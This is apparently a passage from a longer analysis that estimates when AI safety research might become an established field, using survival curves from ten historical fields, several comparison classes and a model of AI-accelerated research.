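Let S(t) be the share of fields still unestablished at age t, as estimated from the ten fields with the unfinished ones included. For a field that has reached age t without success, the chance of success within the next k years is

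1 − S(t + k)/S(t).

A field that began in 2014 was 12 years old in 2026. On the curve, S(12) is 0.9 and S(17) is 0.6, so its chance of becoming established in the next five years is 1 − 0.6/0.9, or 33%. The chance falls to 22% if the field began in 2015 and to zero if it began in 2016.

The estimates jump from one start date to the next because there are only ten cases, not because the prospects of AI safety change that much. Two of the ten fields succeeded at age 16, one at 17 and none between 6 and 15, so a five-year window that reaches age 17 includes three successes and one that ends at 15 includes none. Even the 33% estimate is based on only three successes among the nine fields that were unestablished at age 12. If those nine were a random sample, a 95% interval for the true chance would run from about 7% to 70%.

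Assuming a constant annual success rate smooths the jumps. After age 12, the nine remaining fields were observed for a total of 146 years, each until it succeeded or the data ended, and seven succeeded. The rate is therefore 7/146, or 0.048 a year, which gives a five-year chance of 1 − e^(−5 × 0.048) = 21%. The same method works for the other start dates.

| AI safety counted from | Age in 2026 | Next 5 years, curve | Next 5 years, smoothed | Next 20 years, curve | Next 20 years, smoothed |
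|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 26 | 0% | 9% | 0% | 30% |
| 2005 | 21 | 40% | 17% | 40% | 52% |
| 2014 | 12 | 33% | 21% | 67% | 62% |
| 2015 | 11 | 22% | 20% | 67% | 59% |
| 2016 | 10 | 0% | 19% | 67% | 57% |

The raw curve gives a strange result in the top row because only three of the ten fields were still unestablished after age 26, and the only one of these to succeed did so at 63. Taken literally, the curve implies that an AI safety field founded in 2000 has no chance of success until 2063, when success becomes certain.

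Smoothing removes the absurd results but assumes that a field's chance of success is the same every year after its present age. It also can't correct flaws in the sample. Counting clean meat from 1999 instead of about 1950 raises the smoothed five-year chance for a 2014 start from 21% to 30%. Accounting for fields that died lowers the estimate. If fields of this age also die at a rate of 0.05 a year, which is only a guess, the five-year chance falls from 21% to 19% and the twenty-year chance from 62% to 42%. Missing failures therefore matter much more to someone who thinks there are twenty years left than to someone who thinks there are five.

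These figures show roughly what the ten fields would imply for AI safety if it were typical of them. They are not forecasts, and there are good reasons to compare AI safety with other groups of fields.

### Other comparison classes

People compare AI safety with at least four kinds of past effort. The dates below are the times for each kind, counted from a start in 2015. With a start in 2000, every date would be 15 years earlier.

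| Comparison | Time taken | Date if AI safety began in 2015 | Best reason for the comparison | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology fields | 16 to 26 years for AI, fusion and quantum computing; two others unfinished after 31 and 40 | 2031 to 2041, or later | A difficult technical goal that nobody has reached | Companies already sell the systems that the field studies |
| Funded academic fields | 12 years for bioethics, counted from 1972; 18 or about 30 for molecular biology | 2027 to 2045 | Rich donors set out to build them | Universities took these fields over; much AI safety work happens elsewhere |
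| Social campaigns | Median about 45 years | About 2060 | Success requires companies and governments to change what they do | Only a few developers need to change, at least at first |
| Fairness research in machine learning | About 5 years | About 2020 | Same discipline, companies and conferences | It won attention quickly, but has not settled on remedies |

The comparison with ambitious technologies is the most natural one for technical alignment research. Snodin thought that field-building matters most where private companies will not invest until scientists have done much of the work. Fusion was in that position in the 1950s. AI safety is different because the companies whose products it studies are already rich, and some of them want results now. That could speed the field up, but it also gives those companies a say in which results researchers look for, and outsiders often need their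 permission to study the newest models.

Bioethics is a better match for the part of AI safety that advises governments and companies. Medical scandals created demand for bioethicists' advice, and the Hugging Face break-in may do the same for AI safety. But American doctors had mostly left bioethics to others, whereas AI companies do a lot of their own safety research and might prefer to keep it in-house.

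Campaigns such as the one against tobacco show that knowledge doesn't help until people act on it. The 45-year median is too long for AI safety if a few companies can adopt a new method within months, but it may be about right if safety depends on every government with a large data centre enforcing the same rules.

Fairness research studies how algorithms treat different groups of people. People who favour it as a comparison say that concern about biased algorithms went from marginal to mainstream in roughly five years, and that its scholars soon had posts in government. Much of the later argument was about what fairness means. Suppose an algorithm predicts who will commit another crime. In each of two groups, it flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. If half of the first group reoffend, it wrongly flags 20% of the people who won't. If a fifth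 of the second group reoffend, it wrongly flags only 5% of the people who won't. No imperfect algorithm can equalise all three rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. So a field can persuade nearly everyone that a problem is serious and still be unable to offer engineers a standard that everyone accepts, which matters more for AI safety than widespread concern does.

Of the four comparisons, the technology fields and the funded academic fields seem the best guides because they share AI safety's type of work and funding. If AI safety started in 2015, they suggest it would become established between about 2027 and 2045, though this range counts only fields that succeeded. A start in 2000 would give 2012 to 2030, which fits the view that the field is already established.

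### Time left

Forecasts of when AI systems will be powerful enough for their failures to be catastrophic range from a few years to several decades. Some safety researchers already act on the shorter forecasts. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects artificial general intelligence to take off within two years might feel there is no time to sit and write papers.

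If five years remain, the best comparisons mostly point to dates that are too late, while nearly every comparison gives the field enough time to support itself if forty years remain. The choice of comparison matters most for horizons of 10 to 25 years, so people with such forecasts have the most to gain from a better list of past fields.

The time left is also connected to funding. If AI companies lost most of their value, funders might have less to give, but AI would probably advance more slowly too. Researchers would need salaries to use the extra years, so one commenter in Chen is too optimistic in suggesting that this would be fine because safety funding would be worth much less in that world. An established field could keep going through such a period, which is a good reason to want one even if progress in AI stalls.

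### The case that AI safety is too slow

The best argument for pessimism is that a field can take many years to reach its goal after it is established. This argument does not depend on any particular median. RNA vaccines took 15 years, and fusion power still has not reached its goal. If AI safety also needs 15 years after it is established, and 20 years remain, it has to become established within five. The smoothed probability of that is about 20% if the field started between 2014 and 2016, and lower if it started earlier.

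Including the failed fields would lower the chance further, so survivorship bias does not weaken this argument. AI safety also depends on a few related fortunes, which makes early failure easier to imagine than one would expect from its headcount. Pessimists can also point out that, according to 80,000 Hours, the AI industry is growing even faster than AI safety in both money and staff. A field can grow by half every year and still fall behind if the problem becomes harder as AI systems become more capable.

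The 15-year figure is the weak point of the argument. RNA vaccines had to go through animal studies and clinical trials, and fusion needs enormous machines. Nobody has shown that the final stage of AI safety would be as slow as either. The argument also assumes that the field is not yet established, which is doubtful in the broad sense.

### The case that it can grow quickly

Optimists can answer that calendar age is the wrong measure. If the field grew at a steady rate from 33 people in 2017 to about 1,000 in 2025, it accumulated roughly 2,900 person-years of work, nearly 60% of them in 2024 and 2025. On this measure, a field that is at least ten years old by the calendar has done most of its work in the past few years. Counting each year of its first decade equally repeats the mistake of dating the start of clean meat research to a student's idea in Amsterdam.

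A field can also change suddenly. Among the ten fields, quantum computing and clean meat each went from insecure to established in about three years. AI safety has more money, more recruits and quicker experiments than either had at that stage. If several AI incidents convinced governments to pay for independent research, the independent part of the field could be established by 2030.

A history of successful fields is a good argument that fast growth is possible, but weaker evidence that it is likely, because it leaves out fields that never reached a turning point. Estimates in person-years can also mislead, because extra people cannot speed up work that has to happen in sequence. The known biases in the historical record run in both directions, so pointing to bias does not by itself support optimism.

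### AI systems as researchers

A third group says that no past field is a useful guide, because AI systems can now do part of the research. Growth in every earlier field depended on students earning doctorates and scientists learning new techniques. If a company can copy a capable AI researcher thousands of times, the supply of trained people no longer limits how fast the field can grow. On this view, the choice between 18 and 45 years doesn't matter, because both figures come from fields in which humans did all the work.

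How much time this saves depends on the part of the work that AI can't speed up. Suppose that finishing a research programme would take humans N years, and that AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, with the steps done one after another. The time needed is then

N × [(1 − f) + f/s].

If N is 20 years and AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the programme takes 5.6 years. If AI can do only half the work at that speed, the programme takes 11 years, and even infinitely fast AI could not bring that below 10. AI can probably speed up writing code and running experiments, but it may not speed up deciding which questions matter or whether an apparent success is real.

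The second limit is that the same systems can speed up AI development. Suppose dangerous capabilities were ten years away, and AI help doubled the pace of progress towards them. They would then arrive in five years, and the programme that takes 5.6 years would finish about seven months too late. Without AI help it would have finished ten years too late, so the help is still valuable, but the outcome depends on whether safety or capabilities research gains more. Companies can influence that by choosing how much of their AI labour to use for safety.

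Trust is harder to quantify. A biologist can use an AI system to design an experiment and then check the result in cells, but a safety researcher who uses an AI system to judge whether AI systems are safe is relying on the thing being tested. Researchers would need a way to check the work that does not depend on the system's honesty, and there is no method that the whole field accepts for questions about systems more capable than their examiners. If humans have to do the checking, it could become the step that limits how fast the field moves.

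AI systems that do research would also do little to establish AI safety as a field in the ordinary sense. They can't widen its pool of donors or persuade a university to create a post. 80,000 Hours argues that the social and entrepreneurial skills developed through field-building are hard to automate. AI labour may therefore bring results sooner but leave the field's institutions as dependent on their current donors as before.

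AI safety does differ from past fields, but this is more a reason for uncertainty than for expecting the field to be built quickly. If past fields are no guide, they can't support optimism either, and that includes the optimist's examples of quantum computing and clean meat. The forecast then depends on evidence about what AI systems can do in safety research and how well people can check their work.

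### Results without an established field

The ten fields suggest that AI safety could be useful before it is an established field, contrary to what this section has assumed so far. Good results often came before establishment and attracted the people and money that made the field secure. In all eight successes, the first prototype appeared between the field's origin and its establishment. Snodin found that in six of the eight, a prominent paper did too. Shor published his algorithm two years before quantum computing was established, and Ned Seeman spent about 20 years producing results in DNA nanotechnology before many other groups joined him.

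If what AI safety needs is a discovery, a small and fragile field can therefore produce it. Redwood's work on the Hugging Face break-in is a modest example of useful research by a group that could lose its funding. Someone who expects to have only a few years might reasonably ignore journals and university posts, as Hilton's hypothetical researcher does, and pay the best people to work on the most urgent problems.

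Bridges are safe because engineers learn common standards, inspectors enforce them, and new engineers replace those who retire. If AI safety requires every developer to follow tested rules for many years, it will need institutions that outlast its first donors and the initial alarm. A field that is not yet established could produce a brilliant paper next year, but enforcing the rules would still require inspectors.
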